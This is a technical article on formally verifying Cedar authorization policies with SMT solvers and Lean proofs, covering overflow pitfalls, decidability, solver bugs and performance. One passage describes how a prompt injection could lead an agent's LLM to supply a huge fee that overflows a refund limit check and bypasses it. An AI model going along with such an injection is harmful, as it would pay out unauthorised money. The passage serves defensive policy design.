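A company can also use these analyses to check its own rules by writing each rule as a second policy. To show that the gateway never allows a refund on a disputed order, the shop writes a policy B that permits exactly those refunds and checks that A and B are disjoint. To show that unapproved refunds are always between $1 and $100, it writes a B that permits refunds that are approved or in that range, and checks that A implies B. The shop never deploys B. Both checks would also pass if a typo blocked all refunds, so the shop should also run the "denies all" analysis. To see whether an edit grants any new access, the shop checks whether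 the edited policy implies the old one.

Forbid rules need separate checks. Suppose the shop rewrites its dispute rule and wants to know whether the new version blocks the same refunds. Compared as policy sets, the two versions are equivalent, because a forbid rule on its own allows nothing. Cedar's library therefore has another group of checks that compare which requests individual rules match, whether those rules permit or forbid. One of these could find a refund that the old rule matched and the new one doesn't. The library can also check whether a rule ever causes an error.

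All these results apply only to data that fits the schema and includes every entity that the policy, the request or the data itself refers to. Torlak notes that without this assumption, missing entities would violate nearly every interesting property. For example, if the gateway failed to load an order's record, Cedar would skip any forbid rule that reads the order's attributes. The analysis assumes the record is there, so the shop has to make sure its gateway always supplies it.

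### The Cedar Analysis tools

Developers can run these checks with open-source tools. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents the symbolic compiler and a command-line program that shows two ways to use the compiler.

One command compares an old policy set with a new one, separately for each action and combination of types. If each set implies the other, they are equivalent. If only the old set implies the new one, the new one is more permissive, and if only the new set implies the old one, the new one is less permissive. If neither implies the other, each allows something that the other denies, and the program reports them as incomparable.

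In AWS's example of a photo-sharing application, the original policy is a single rule that lets users view and comment on a photo if they own it, or if it is a PNG or JPEG file and isn't private. A developer splits this into three simpler rules. One permits access for owners, another permits access to PNG and JPEG files, and a forbid rule blocks access to private files.

The program reports that the new version is less permissive for both viewing and commenting, although it looks equivalent. The forbid rule also applies to owners, who can no longer see their own private photos. The developer fixes this by removing the forbid rule and adding `unless { resource.private }` to the rule for PNG and JPEG files. The program then reports that the versions are equivalent.

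The other command checks a single policy set for mistakes. It finds permit rules that have contradictory conditions, that add nothing because another permit already allows the same requests, or that a forbid rule cancels completely. The rules that blocked every refund for gold customers have that last defect. The program also reports any action the policy always denies.

Torlak ran a similar demonstration tool on eight example applications that Cedar's developers published to teach people how to write Cedar policies. It found potential mistakes in three, all involving rules that were redundant or that another rule made ineffective.

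### A refund that overflows

A small difference between a formula and the policy language can make a proof worthless. Suppose the shop starts charging a fee on some refunds and wants the total to stay within $100. It permits all refunds and then forbids those over the limit:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"payRefund", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"payRefund", resource)
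when { context.amount + context.fee > 100 };
```

The shop asks whether this policy could allow a refund of more than $100 when the fee is at least 0. An analyst who uses ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit, would write:

```
not (amount + fee > 100)  and  amount > 100  and  fee ≥ 0
```

This is unsatisfiable. An amount of at least 101 plus a fee of at least 0 gives a total of at least 101, so the forbid rule always applies. The analyst would conclude that the limit holds.

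But the limit doesn't hold in Cedar. The largest `Long` is 2⁶³ − 1, or about 9.2 quintillion. If the amount is 2⁶³ − 1 and the fee is 1, the addition overflows and fails. Cedar skips the forbid rule, the permit rule applies, and the gateway allows the refund.

No payment system would pay out 9.2 quintillion dollars, but the addition also fails with an amount of 750 and a fee of 2⁶³ − 1, and a $750 refund goes through. An attacker who controls the fee could therefore bypass the limit with a refund of any size. In an agent, the LLM may supply both numbers. Strands Agents' *strands.vended interventions.cedar.cedar authorization*, which documents part of a toolkit for building agents, describes a component that evaluates Cedar policies before each tool call and places the tool's arguments in the context. A prompt injection could then make the LLM supply the enormous fee.

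Cedar's symbolic compiler would find the problem because it translates the addition with a case for `none`. This query involves no sets, so an analyst can also write it directly for Z3:

```python
from z3 import *

amount, fee = BitVecs('amount fee', 64)
fits = And(BVAddNoOverflow(amount, fee, True),
           BVAddNoUnderflow(amount, fee))
forbidden = And(fits, amount + fee > 100)

s = Solver()
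s.add(Not(forbidden), amount > 100, fee >= 0)
print(s.check())        # sat
```

The variable `fits` is true when the sum fits in 64 bits. The forbid rule blocks a refund only if the sum fits and is more than 100. Z3 finds the formula satisfiable, and every model it can return describes a refund whose sum overflows.

The shop can fix the policy by deleting the forbid rule and putting the limit in the permit rule:

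```
permit (principal, action == Action::"payRefund", resource)
when { context.amount + context.fee <= 100 };
```

An overflow still causes an error, but Cedar now skips the permit rule. No other rule allows the refund, so Cedar denies it. In the Python query, the first constraint changes from `Not(forbidden)` to `And(fits, amount + fee <= 100)`, and Z3 returns "unsatisfiable".

Using 64-bit numbers without checking for overflow wouldn't be enough. Bit-vector addition wraps around, so 2⁶³ − 1 plus 1 gives −2⁶³, which is less than 100. With the forbid rule, this leads to the right answer by accident. With the corrected permit rule, the solver would report that the policy allows the enormous refund, although Cedar denies it. The three translations give these answers to the shop's question:

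| Translation | Limit in the forbid rule | Limit in the permit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded whole numbers | no such refund (wrong) | no such refund (correct) |
| 64-bit numbers that wrap around | finds a refund (correct) | finds a refund (false alarm) |
| 64-bit numbers with errors as `none` | finds a refund (correct) | no such refund (correct) |

The earlier refund queries could safely use Z3's unbounded `Int` because they only compared the amount with small constants. `Int` can give wrong answers when a policy does arithmetic whose result might not fit in Cedar's 64-bit integers.

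If the shop has to keep a forbid rule, perhaps because other teams can add permit rules, it can rewrite the condition so that it never fails:

```
when { context.fee < 0 || context.amount > 100 - context.fee }
```

Cedar evaluates the subtraction only if the fee is at least 0, and the result then always fits in 64 bits. The new condition also blocks negative fees. Without it, a refund of 150 with a fee of −60 would be allowed. The library's check for errors would flag the original forbid rule and pass this one.

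### Running Cedar's queries on Z3

Cedar's tools send their queries to cvc5 rather than Z3. According to Cedar's documentation for the solver interface, cvc5 is the only supported solver, and the `symcc` command in Cedar's command-line program takes the path to a cvc5 executable. Torlak's published timings used cvc5 version 1.1.1.

The main reason is that Cedar's encoding relies on sets. It uses a set for the groups that contain each entity, so even a policy with no `Set` attributes needs set operations if it tests group membership. SMT-LIB has standard theories for bit-vectors, strings and datatypes, but Cutler and colleagues point out that it has none for finite sets. They therefore used cvc5's own theory of finite sets. cvc5's *Theory Reference* lists the theory's operators, which include union, intersection, membership and subset.

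Cedar's sets are always finite, but Z3 has traditionally encoded sets as arrays, which can represent infinite sets. A translation to arrays could still work if the program that reads Z3's model replaced any infinite set with a finite one that gives the same result.

The finite-set solver in version 5.0 made Z3 a more practical alternative. According to Z3's release notes, the solver supports union, intersection, difference, membership and subset. These cover the set operations in Cedar that Cutler and colleagues describe. `in` and `contains` need membership, `containsAll` needs subset, and `containsAny` can be expressed by checking that an intersection isn't empty. None of these Cedar operations corresponds to a feature that Z3 supports only partially, such as applying a function to every member of a set.

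To try Z3, an analyst can have Cedar's library write its queries to a file instead of sending them to a solver. In this mode the library always reports "unknown", so the analyst has to run Z3 on the file to get an answer. The queries need some editing first because they use cvc5's names, such as `Set` for the type and `set.member` for the membership test. In Z3 the type is `FiniteSet`, and the membership test is `set.in` in Z3's *theory finite set*, a log of code changes from October 2025.

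If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", the analyst needs nothing more from the solver. If it returns "satisfiable", the analyst would have to write a new reader for Z3's models before the extractor could turn them into requests and data, because Cedar's existing reader is written for cvc5's format. The new code would also need careful testing. Cedar's documentation lists the step that writes formulas as SMT-LIB text as trusted, meaning that the Lean proofs don't cover it, so an error in the renamed operators could produce a wrong answer without warning.

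The finite-set solver is also new. On July 27, ten days after the release of version 5.0, Z3's developers fixed a bug in the operator that counts a set's members. Z3 had accepted the claim that the set containing 1 and 2 has exactly one member. Cedar's set operations don't count members, so this bug wouldn't have affected its queries. But according to Z3's list of open projects, the solver began as work in a class, and someone still needs to check whether it reasons correctly about sets that have only a finite number of possible members. These include Cedar sets of true-or-false values or 64-bit integers, but not groups of entities, because an entity's ID can be any string. Until that check is done, an analyst could run queries about such sets on both solvers and investigate any disagreement.

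## Which policy questions are decidable, and what has been proved

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that first-order logic is undecidable. First-order logic combines "and", "or" and "not" with the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". Its formulas can describe the steps of any computer program, so a procedure that decided every formula would also decide whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible. A solver can still find a contradiction if one exists, provided it searches thoroughly, but if there is none, the search may never end.

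A policy language can avoid this problem if its rules always translate into formulas from a decidable class. Most of the useful classes have no quantifiers:

| Formulas without quantifiers | Decidable? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and uninterpreted functions | yes | NP-complete |
| Linear arithmetic | yes | NP-complete |
| 64-bit bit-vectors | yes | NP-complete |
| Finite sets with membership, union and subset | yes | NP-complete |
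| Strings matched against fixed regular expressions | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Equations between joined strings | yes | NP-hard, within PSPACE |
| Equations between joined strings, with length comparisons | unknown | |
| Polynomial equations over whole numbers | no | |

For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is easy to check, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time on some inputs. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, although a solver can handle them with a moderate amount of memory. Combining conditions with "and" and "or" is enough to make checking a formula as hard as SAT, which is NP-complete. Some of these problems become easy without those connectives. For example, congruence closure can check a plain list of equalities in time that grows only slightly faster than the list.

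Multiplying whole-number variables together makes arithmetic undecidable. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no procedure can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. The proof doesn't apply to Cedar's 64-bit numbers, which have a finite number of possible values, but multiplication can still make a query very slow. In the version of Cedar that Cutler and colleagues describe, a rule can multiply a number only by a constant.

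### Strings

A rule could let an agent read only the files in its user's home folder by requiring `path = "/home/" + user + "/" + rest`, where `+` joins strings. This is a word equation, an equation between strings with unknown parts. Gennadiĭ Makanin proved in 1977 that word equations are decidable, as *Quadratic word equations with regular constraints and the exponent of periodicity* (2025) recounts. They remain decidable if each unknown part must also match a regular expression.

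Nobody knows whether word equations remain decidable when the formula also compares lengths, for instance by requiring `user` to be shorter than `rest`. *The Diophantine Problem with constraints in some free-by-cyclic groups* (Ciobanu, Gray and Levine, October 2026) calls this a major open question and notes that a proof of undecidability would give a new proof of Matiyasevich's result. Solvers accept such formulas and answer many of them, but they have no method that always works.

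Other additions make the problem undecidable. *The Satisfiability of Extended Word Equations* (2018) proves this for several extensions of practical interest. *Chain-Free String Constraints*, by Abdulla, Atig and colleagues, gives the example of combining word equations and lengths with transducers. Transducers are simple machines that rewrite a string as they read it, and one could describe how a program decodes a web address.

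Restricting equations to the "straight-line" fragment can help. In this fragment, a formula builds each string from strings it has already defined, like a program without loops. According to *The Power of Regular Constraint Propagation (Technical Report)* (2025), the fragment is decidable even with length comparisons, although some formulas may need exponential memory. In 2025, Havlena, Hečko and colleagues settled a long-standing question by showing that conditions of the form "this string does not contain that one" are decidable when each unknown part only has to match a regular expression. A rule that an agent's shell command must not contain the user's password has this form.

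### What Cedar leaves out

Cedar avoids the difficult string problems because its rules can't join strings or measure their length. They can only check whether a string equals another string or matches a fixed pattern with `*`. To limit an agent to its user's home folder, a developer could make each folder an entity and write `resource in principal.home`.

Cedar also has no general regular expressions. Policy analysis would remain decidable with textbook regular expressions, but many programming languages add backreferences, which require one part of a string to repeat an earlier part. It is undecidable whether two expressions with backreferences match the same strings.

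The lack of loops has a larger effect on what developers can write. Suppose the shop wants to limit each customer to $500 in refunds per day. A Cedar rule can test whether a set contains a value, but it can't add up the day's refunds. The shop's own program has to compute the total and put it in the context, perhaps as `refundedToday`. The solver can then check the rule for every possible total, but the shop still needs to test the code that computes it.

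Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project, can express more. A Rego rule can search all the data it receives, call functions for arithmetic and strings, and build new values. Cutler and colleagues argue that an analyzer for Rego would be hard to build because Rego is based on Datalog, a query language for which it is undecidable whether two programs are equivalent. That result depends on recursive rules, which Rego's compiler rejects, so it doesn't apply to Rego directly. But a Rego rule can search the data and negate the result, which is enough to express any first-order query over a database, and the equivalence of such queries is also undecidable. An analyzer could still cover part of Rego, or return "unknown" for some policies.

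Rego has no built-in notion of group membership either. In the Rego version of the to-do list application, Cutler and colleagues had to find a user's teams with a library function that searches a graph. Cedar has a built-in operator for group membership, `in`, so its symbolic compiler can rely on known facts about groups.

### Groups without quantifiers

Two of those facts seem to require quantifiers. No group can contain itself, and membership is transitive, so a member of a team also belongs to every group that contains the team. If `groups(t)` is the set of all groups that contain t, directly or through other groups, the facts are:

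```
for every t:         t ∉ groups(t)
for every s and t:   if t ∈ groups(s), then groups(t) ⊆ groups(s)
```

Cutler and colleagues found that these statements make the encoding undecidable and lead to timeouts or "unknown".

The compiler solves the problem by stating the two facts only for the entities a rule can look at, which are finite in number. To find them, it collects all the expressions in the rule that refer to an entity. This collection is the rule's footprint. For example, the footprint of `principal in resource.readers` consists of `principal`, `resource` and `resource.readers`.

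Take the condition `Team::"A" in Team::"B" && Team::"B" in Team::"A"`, which can never be true because it describes a loop. Its footprint contains only the two teams, so the compiler adds four constraints:

```
A ∉ groups(A)
B ∉ groups(B)
if B ∈ groups(A), then groups(B) ⊆ groups(A)
if A ∈ groups(B), then groups(A) ⊆ groups(B)
```

The condition puts B in groups(A) and A in groups(B). By the third constraint, everything in groups(B) is also in groups(A), so A is in groups(A). This contradicts the first constraint, so the solver correctly returns "unsatisfiable". The number of constraints grows roughly with the square of the number of expressions in the footprint, because transitivity involves pairs.

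The solver's model can still contain loops outside the footprint, as with the category "All" in Torlak's course example. The counterexample extractor can safely remove every entity outside the footprint from all its groups, because the rule doesn't depend on those memberships. The repaired hierarchy also satisfies both facts. An entity that belongs to no groups can't belong to itself. If an entity in the footprint belongs to a group outside it, transitivity holds because that group now belongs to no groups.

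### What the Lean proofs establish

Cutler and colleagues first proved on paper that the translation was correct. SymCert replaces that argument with proofs that Lean checks, and it covers all the features of Cedar 4.4.

The central theorem is that a Cedar expression and the compiler's translation of it always give the same result on the same request and data, including when the result is an error. Torlak proved this in two steps. One shows that the compiler computes the same answer as Cedar when it receives actual values instead of unknowns. The other shows that substituting values before translation gives the same result as substituting them afterward. For example, an analyst could translate `context.amount <= 100` with an unknown amount and then set the amount to 80, or set it to 80 first and then translate, and the answer would be "true" either way. Given these two steps, the proof of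 the central theorem takes four lines of Lean.

Torlak then proved that the constraints on groups never rule out valid data, so they can't hide a real counterexample. Another theorem shows that whenever the solver's model satisfies the constraints, the extractor produces a valid request and database on which the policies behave as they did in the model.

Together, these results show that the "denies all" analysis is sound and complete. It never misses a valid request that the policy allows, and every counterexample it reports is real. Torlak proved the same for the other four standard analyses. AWS's older analyzer, Zelkova, is sound but not complete.

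A real database is finite, but the solver's model describes infinitely many entities. The proofs therefore assume that every mentioned entity is in the data. Under this assumption, adding more entities can't change a decision, so Torlak could treat the model as a very large database.

The theorems also assume that the solver answers correctly, and they don't cover decidability. Cutler and colleagues based their decidability claim on the choice of theories and the absence of quantifiers.

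Torlak recorded how much work each part took:

| Part | Lines of model | Lines of proof | Hours on model | Hours on proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler and basic operations | 1,377 | 16,538 | 81 | 327 |
| Authorizer | 16 | 411 | 1 | 11 |
| Group constraints and extractor | 280 | 4,798 | 29 | 167 |
| Connection to the solver | 566 | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| Total | 2,239 | 21,747 | 158 | 505 |

Almost half of the proof concerns basic operations, such as "not" and set membership, and the functions that simplify them. The later proofs could reuse these results. An earlier attempt in Dafny, another verification language, produced about 8,000 lines of proof for only part of Cedar, and those proofs were fragile and hard to reuse.

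New analyses took little work once this foundation was in place. The five standard ones took 39 lines and less than an hour to write, and 512 lines and seven hours to prove. New language features took longer. A developer new to Lean needed eight days to add dates and durations. Adding tags, which attach named values to entities, took four days.

### Code outside the proofs

Anyone who relies on these theorems has to trust Lean's proof checker, which is deliberately small. They also have to trust the solver and the 566 lines that connect it to the Lean code.

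The analysis service at AWS runs a Rust version of the code, and nobody has proved that it matches the Lean version. Instead, AWS compares the two every day on randomly generated inputs. These tests could miss a difference between the versions.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains why the Cedar team took the same approach to the code that evaluates policies. Running the Lean code in production would have meant compiling it to C and debugging the result, with few libraries and few developers who knew Lean. Tools for verifying Rust code couldn't yet handle much of Rust's standard library. The team therefore wrote simple models in Lean, proved properties of the models, and tested the Rust code against them with millions of random inputs. According to Lean's website, AWS doesn't release a new version of Cedar unless its model, proofs and tests are up to date.

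A policy, a request and a database generated randomly and independently would rarely fit together, so most such inputs would only test how Cedar handles errors. To avoid this, one of the team's generators first creates a schema, then data that fits it, and then policies and requests that use the data.

Work on the proofs revealed four bugs in the type checker, including one that could keep it from finishing. The random tests found 21 more bugs in Cedar, eight of them in the code that reads and formats policy text. The parser has no Lean model, so the team tested it by printing a policy, reading it back in and checking that nothing had changed.

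AI has since made proofs about Rust code much easier to produce. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, write three Rust programs totaling 87,245 lines and prove them correct with Verus, a verification tool for Rust. A proof of Cedar's Rust code may therefore be more practical now than it was in 2024.

### Wrong answers from solvers

Researchers find many solver bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. Wrong answers are harder to notice than crashes, but testers can catch them by comparing several solvers or by using problems small enough to try every value. Philipp writes that fuzzing has uncovered dozens of soundness bugs in solvers, most of them in Z3.

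Maltsis and Winterer (2026), in *Typed Template Fuzzing*, included Z3 and cvc5 in a six-month test of 27 programs. They had an LLM mark the type of each expression in sample inputs. Their tool replaced expressions with others of the same type, so an average of 96% of the new inputs were valid. They reported 135 bugs across all the programs. This total includes crashes, so it doesn't measure how often the two solvers give wrong answers.

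Philipp's tests found a wrong "unsatisfiable" in Z3's new finite-set solver. The formula requires a set B that contains 0, has no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four members when joined with itself:

```
B ⊆ {0, 1, 2, 3},   0 ∈ B,   |B ∪ B| = 4
```

The union of a set with itself is the same set, so B = {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution. But Z3 returned "unsatisfiable" in every version Philipp tried, from 5.1.0 to a development build with fixes for other finite-set bugs. The same solver returned "satisfiable" for a formula with no solution. Philipp reported three Z3 bugs on November 18, and the developers closed all three reports within three days, two with a fix.

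This bug, like the counting bug that Z3's developers fixed in July, wouldn't affect Cedar's queries, but an analyst who runs those queries on Z3 would depend on the same finite-set solver. Philipp found soundness defects in four other solvers but not in cvc5. This is only weak evidence that cvc5 is reliable, because Philipp used it as a reference for checking other solvers.

### Proof certificates

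A solver can support an "unsatisfiable" result with a proof certificate, a list of small steps that lead from the query to a contradiction. A separate program, the checker, verifies each step. The checker can be much simpler than the solver because it doesn't have to search for the proof.

Consider again whether the gateway could allow an unapproved refund of more than $500. As before, A stands for "amount ≤ 100", B for "amount > 500" and M for "approved". A simplified certificate could look like this:

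```
1   A or M            from the query
2   B                 from the query
3   not M             from the query
4   not A or not B    arithmetic: add amount ≤ 100 and 500 < amount
5   contradiction     from 3, 1, 2 and 4
```

For line 4, the checker adds the two inequalities. The amounts cancel, which leaves 500 < 100, so A and B can't both be true. For line 5, it applies the earlier lines in the listed order. Line 3 makes M false, line 1 then makes A true, and line 2 makes B true, which contradicts line 4. If the solver had made a mistake in one of these steps, the checker would reject the certificate.

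Philipp extended Z3 to write certificates in this style and had the AI agents build two separate checkers, each with a proof that it accepts only valid certificates. They tested the system on 3,726 queries that Verus had sent to Z3 while verifying 20 Rust packages, including the checkers, and all of them passed. The checking, including the last step of Verus's translation, took about as long as the original verification.

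The two checkers cover equality, arithmetic, datatypes and instances of "for every" statements. A separate program handles queries with bit-vectors by translating them into Boolean formulas and checking a proof from a SAT solver. Philipp's system doesn't cover strings or finite sets. Cedar needs strings for the ID of every entity and sets for group membership, so the system can't handle most Cedar queries.

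cvc5 can also produce proofs in several formats. A tool called lean-smt replays some of them in Lean, which would suit Cedar because SymCert's proofs are already in Lean. However, Philipp notes that existing checkers for SMT proofs skip some steps or cover only some of a solver's rules and theories.

A valid certificate can also prove the wrong thing. Sundance, a new solver that produces proofs, ignored the commands that remove an old question before the next one. It could therefore find a contradiction between an old question and a new one and produce a valid proof of it. A team that checks many questions about one policy could get a false "unsatisfiable" this way. Philipp's checkers guard against this by parsing the original query themselves, so users have to trust the parsing code.

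Checkers can have bugs too. Philipp found that drat-trim, a widely used checker for SAT proofs, read −010 as −8 because it took the leading zero to mean base 8, so it accepted a proof that a satisfiable formula had no solution. In a test of the new checkers, swapping two commands produced a version that still passed formal verification but printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The formal proof had covered the checking but not the printed result, and the agents had to extend it.

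## How fast policy queries run, and why some are slow

A solver can take years to answer even a decidable question, so policy analysis is only useful if real queries finish quickly. Zelkova, AWS's analyzer for cloud access policies, has the longest track record, having run in production since about 2018.

### Zelkova

AWS customers control access to their cloud files and servers with policies in a language separate from Cedar. A policy is a list of statements that each allow or deny some requests. As in Cedar, a deny overrides any allow, and AWS denies any request that no statement allows. Statements describe users, actions and resources with strings, where `*` stands for any number of characters and `?` for exactly one.

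*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano et al., 2018) gives the example of a university course. One policy lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. A second policy lets everyone read all the course's files, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova can prove that the second policy allows everything the first one does. The reverse is false, because the second policy lets people outside the university read the answers.

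Zelkova translates simple patterns into simple string tests. For `ab*bc`, the string must start with "ab", end with "bc" and not be "abc", because "abc" would pass the first two tests by using the same b twice. This method fails for `a*b*c*d`, because testing that the string contains a b and a c would also accept "acbd", which has them in the wrong order. Zelkova therefore uses regular expressions for patterns with more than two `*` wildcards or any `?`. It represents internet addresses as bit-vectors, so a solver can prove, for example, that every address starting with 11.22.33 also starts with 11.22.

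Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, had trouble with some of these regular expressions. Neither could determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No such string exists, because the first wildcard in the second pattern can match the extra b. Both solvers used methods designed for word equations, a more general problem than pattern matching.

AWS therefore wrote Z3AUTOMATA, an extension of Z3 that turns each regular expression into a finite automaton. An automaton reads a string one character at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, which record how much of the pattern it has matched. To find a string that matches one pattern but not another, a program can run both automata side by side and look for a pair of states in which only the first accepts. The number of pairs is finite, so the search always ends. However, an automaton can have exponentially more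 states than its pattern has characters.

Zelkova ran all three solvers at once and took the first answer. Backes and colleagues counted which solver won on two million randomly selected checks:

| Result | Z3 | CVC4 | Z3AUTOMATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | 965,092 | 34,908 | 0 |
| Satisfiable | 959,543 | 39,932 | 525 |

Z3AUTOMATA won only 525 times, but often on queries that the other solvers would never have finished. It never won on unsatisfiable queries because the contradiction always came from simple string conditions, which the other solvers handled quickly.

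In 2018, Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policies and build the formulas. The solvers, hardware and questions have changed since, so this figure is mainly of historical interest.

Zelkova handled between a few million and tens of millions of requests a day at that time. Torlak says it now handles a billion a day, a level AWS had already reached by 2022. Much of the growth came from services that recheck policies at regular intervals and whenever the policies change.

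### Several policies at once

Zelkova analyzes one policy at a time, but several policies can apply to the same AWS request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) explains why analyzing each policy separately and combining the results can give the wrong answer.

In one example, a role called Ace in account 111 tries to read photos stored in account 222. AWS allows this only if policies in both accounts grant access. The policy on the photos grants access to account 111, and Ace's own policy lets Ace read the photos, so AWS allows the request. But because the policy on the photos doesn't name Ace, an analyzer that checks only that policy, with Ace as the principal, would conclude that it doesn't allow the request.

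The new model checks the policy on the photos twice, once for Ace and once for Ace's account:

```
allowed = Ace's policy allows Ace
          and (the photo policy allows Ace
               or the photo policy allows account 111)
          and no policy explicitly denies the request
```

Barnett and colleagues tested the model on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and it always agreed with AWS's real authorization engine. A program they wrote to follow AWS's public documentation gave wrong answers in two unusual cases, and AWS corrected the documentation.

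On a million requests, the analysis took a median of 182 milliseconds, and 99% finished within 349 milliseconds. One security team had previously combined policies by hand for Zelkova. On 3,819 of the team's requests, the new model took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. The team switched anyway, partly because the tests showed that the model matched the real engine.

### Cedar's timings

A gateway evaluates its policy on every tool call, but policy analysis only has to run when someone changes the policy or the schema. Analysis can therefore be thousands of times slower than evaluation without delaying the agent.

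In tests that Cedar's designers ran in 2024, Cedar took a median of 4 to 5 microseconds to evaluate a request in a document-sharing application and about 11 microseconds in a code-hosting application. Across these two and a to-do list application, Cedar was on average 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. It was 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA, another open-source authorization system, although the test used an in-memory version of OpenFGA that its developers hadn't optimized.

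In one timing test, each rule that covered a list of actions was split into one rule per action. The median time to check that the old and new policies were equivalent ranged from 45 to 120 milliseconds across applications, with more than half of that time spent in the solver. A new action was then added to the schema as a member of one of the listed actions. This made the policies differ, because the original rule's `in` test covers the new action but the `==` tests in the split rules don't. Finding this difference took 55 to 134 milliseconds.

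Torlak later timed a larger set of checks on the eight example applications from Cedar's developers.

| Application | Rules | Combinations of types | Queries | Median solving time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocumentCloud | 15 | 11 | 448 | under 1 ms | 7 s |
| SalesOrgs | 10 | 13 | 318 | under 1 ms | 4 s |
| GitHub | 9 | 11 | 224 | under 1 ms | 2 s |
| TinyTodo | 7 | 9 | 195 | 24 ms | 4 s |
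| HotelChains | 6 | 12 | 198 | 23 ms | 3 s |
| StreamingService | 6 | 8 | 117 | under 1 ms | 2 s |
| TagsNRoles | 2 | 3 | 20 | 37 ms | 1 s |
| TaxPreparer | 2 | 1 | 7 | 25 ms | under 1 s |

All 1,527 queries together took about 23 seconds on a computer with a 2 GHz quad-core processor. The medians below 1 millisecond are probably due to the compiler's simplifications, which can settle a query before the solver does much work. Some queries must have taken much longer than the median, because the 448 queries for DocumentCloud took 7 seconds, an average of about 16 milliseconds.

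The three applications with possible mistakes were DocumentCloud, SalesOrgs and TinyTodo. The largest of the eight policies has 15 rules, so the timings are weak evidence of how fast queries would run for a company with hundreds of rules.

### How the number of queries grows

Torlak's tool checks whether each rule always allows or always denies, and it compares rules in pairs. A policy with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so TaxPreparer, with two rules, has one. Its seven queries would fit two checks on each rule and three on the pair (one for implication in each direction and one for equivalence).

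DocumentCloud's 15 rules make 105 pairs. At the same rate, checking them would take 30 + 3 × 105 = 345 queries for each combination of types, or 3,795 for all 11 combinations. The tool ran only 448, presumably because many rules apply to only a few actions, so it could skip the other queries.

Without such savings, the number of queries grows roughly with the square of the number of rules. A thousand rules make 499,500 pairs, which would mean about 16.5 million queries for 11 combinations. At 16 milliseconds each, they would take about three days on one computer. The queries are independent, so a company could divide them among many computers. When someone adds a rule, the tool only needs to compare it with the existing ones.

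The number of combinations can grow too. If each of an agent's tools is a separate action, every new tool adds at least one combination.

Questions about a whole policy can be answered without pairing rules. For example, checking that an edit grants no new access takes one query per combination, however many rules the policy has. But each query contains all the rules that could apply, so it may take longer to solve.

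### What makes a query slow

Strings were Zelkova's biggest performance problem. Backes and colleagues found that a small change in how they wrote a query could make Z3 or CVC4 go from solving it quickly to never finishing.

Quantifiers can make a solver generate new instances forever. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, give this example:

```
for every x:   f(x + 1) > f(x)
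f(0) > 0
f(3) < 0
```

E-matching starts from f(0) and adds f(1) > f(0). The new term f(1) leads to f(2) > f(1), and then f(3) > f(2). Together these make f(3) greater than 0, which contradicts the last line. Without that line, the solver would find no contradiction and could continue to f(4), f(5) and so on. Solvers therefore let users limit the length of such chains, and return "unknown" if the allowed instances don't lead to a contradiction.

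Cedar's queries avoid quantifiers, but Teleport's prototype uses them to make statements about all strings when handling functions such as extracting the name from an email address. Teleport warns that these statements could cause sudden slowdowns.

Multiplication also slows queries. Bit-blasting needs 64 similar steps to add two 64-bit numbers, but multiplying them by the schoolbook method starts with 64 × 64 = 4,096 one-bit products, and the formula must also encode their sum. *Scalable Bit-Blasting with Abstractions* (Niemetz, Preiner and Zohar, 2024) reports that arithmetic can already cause problems at 32 bits. The paper's method starts with a simpler approximation of the slow operations and makes it more precise only when necessary.

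### The same query in a different order

Changes that don't affect a query's meaning, such as renaming variables or reordering conditions, can still affect whether a solver finishes. Researchers call this instability. Reordering can change the solver's early decisions, and *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) notes that the resulting search may take exponentially more or less time.

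Most research on instability uses queries from program verification. *Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for measuring instability and applies it to 17,043 queries. The study generated more than three million queries in total and used about 578 days of processor time.

Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, tested Z3 and cvc5 on 60,000 query variants made only by reordering each query's assertions. They counted a query as unstable if its variants' solving times varied widely or only some variants finished within 20 minutes. Between 0% and 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source of the queries. The highest rate was 29%, for Z3 on difficult queries from model checking, a method of searching for errors in programs. In some cases the original query took almost 16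 minutes while a reordered version took almost no time.

Harder queries tended to be less stable. The time limit also affected which queries looked stable. A query whose times range from 1 second to 10 minutes looks stable with a 20-minute limit but not with a 30-second one.

AWS found instability in policy queries too. Its engineers took about 15,000 Zelkova queries and made five shuffled versions of each by reordering parts and renaming variables. cvc5 solved more of the original queries than CVC4 did, but its times varied more after shuffling, and some shuffled queries timed out.

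Cebeci and colleagues found that one common cause of instability is the limit on the length of chains of instances. Suppose the limit is 3 and the solver needs f(2) to reach a contradiction at f(3). One general statement produces f(2) directly but counts as three steps. Another produces it in two ordinary steps. If the solver uses the first statement first, it records a depth of 3 for f(2), can't take the next step, and returns "unknown". If it records a depth of 2 instead, it reaches f(3) and returns "unsatisfiable".

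Their solution is to keep the smallest depth found so far, even after the solver undoes the decisions that led to it. They tested this on 5,500 variants of 55 queries, most of which were known to be difficult for solvers. "Unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29, and the number of queries that switched between "unsatisfiable" and "unknown" fell from 27 to 4. Timeouts fell slightly, from 1,813 to 1,779. Z3 has included the change since version 5.0, and the change could help analyzers for policy languages that need quantifiers.

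### Simpler queries

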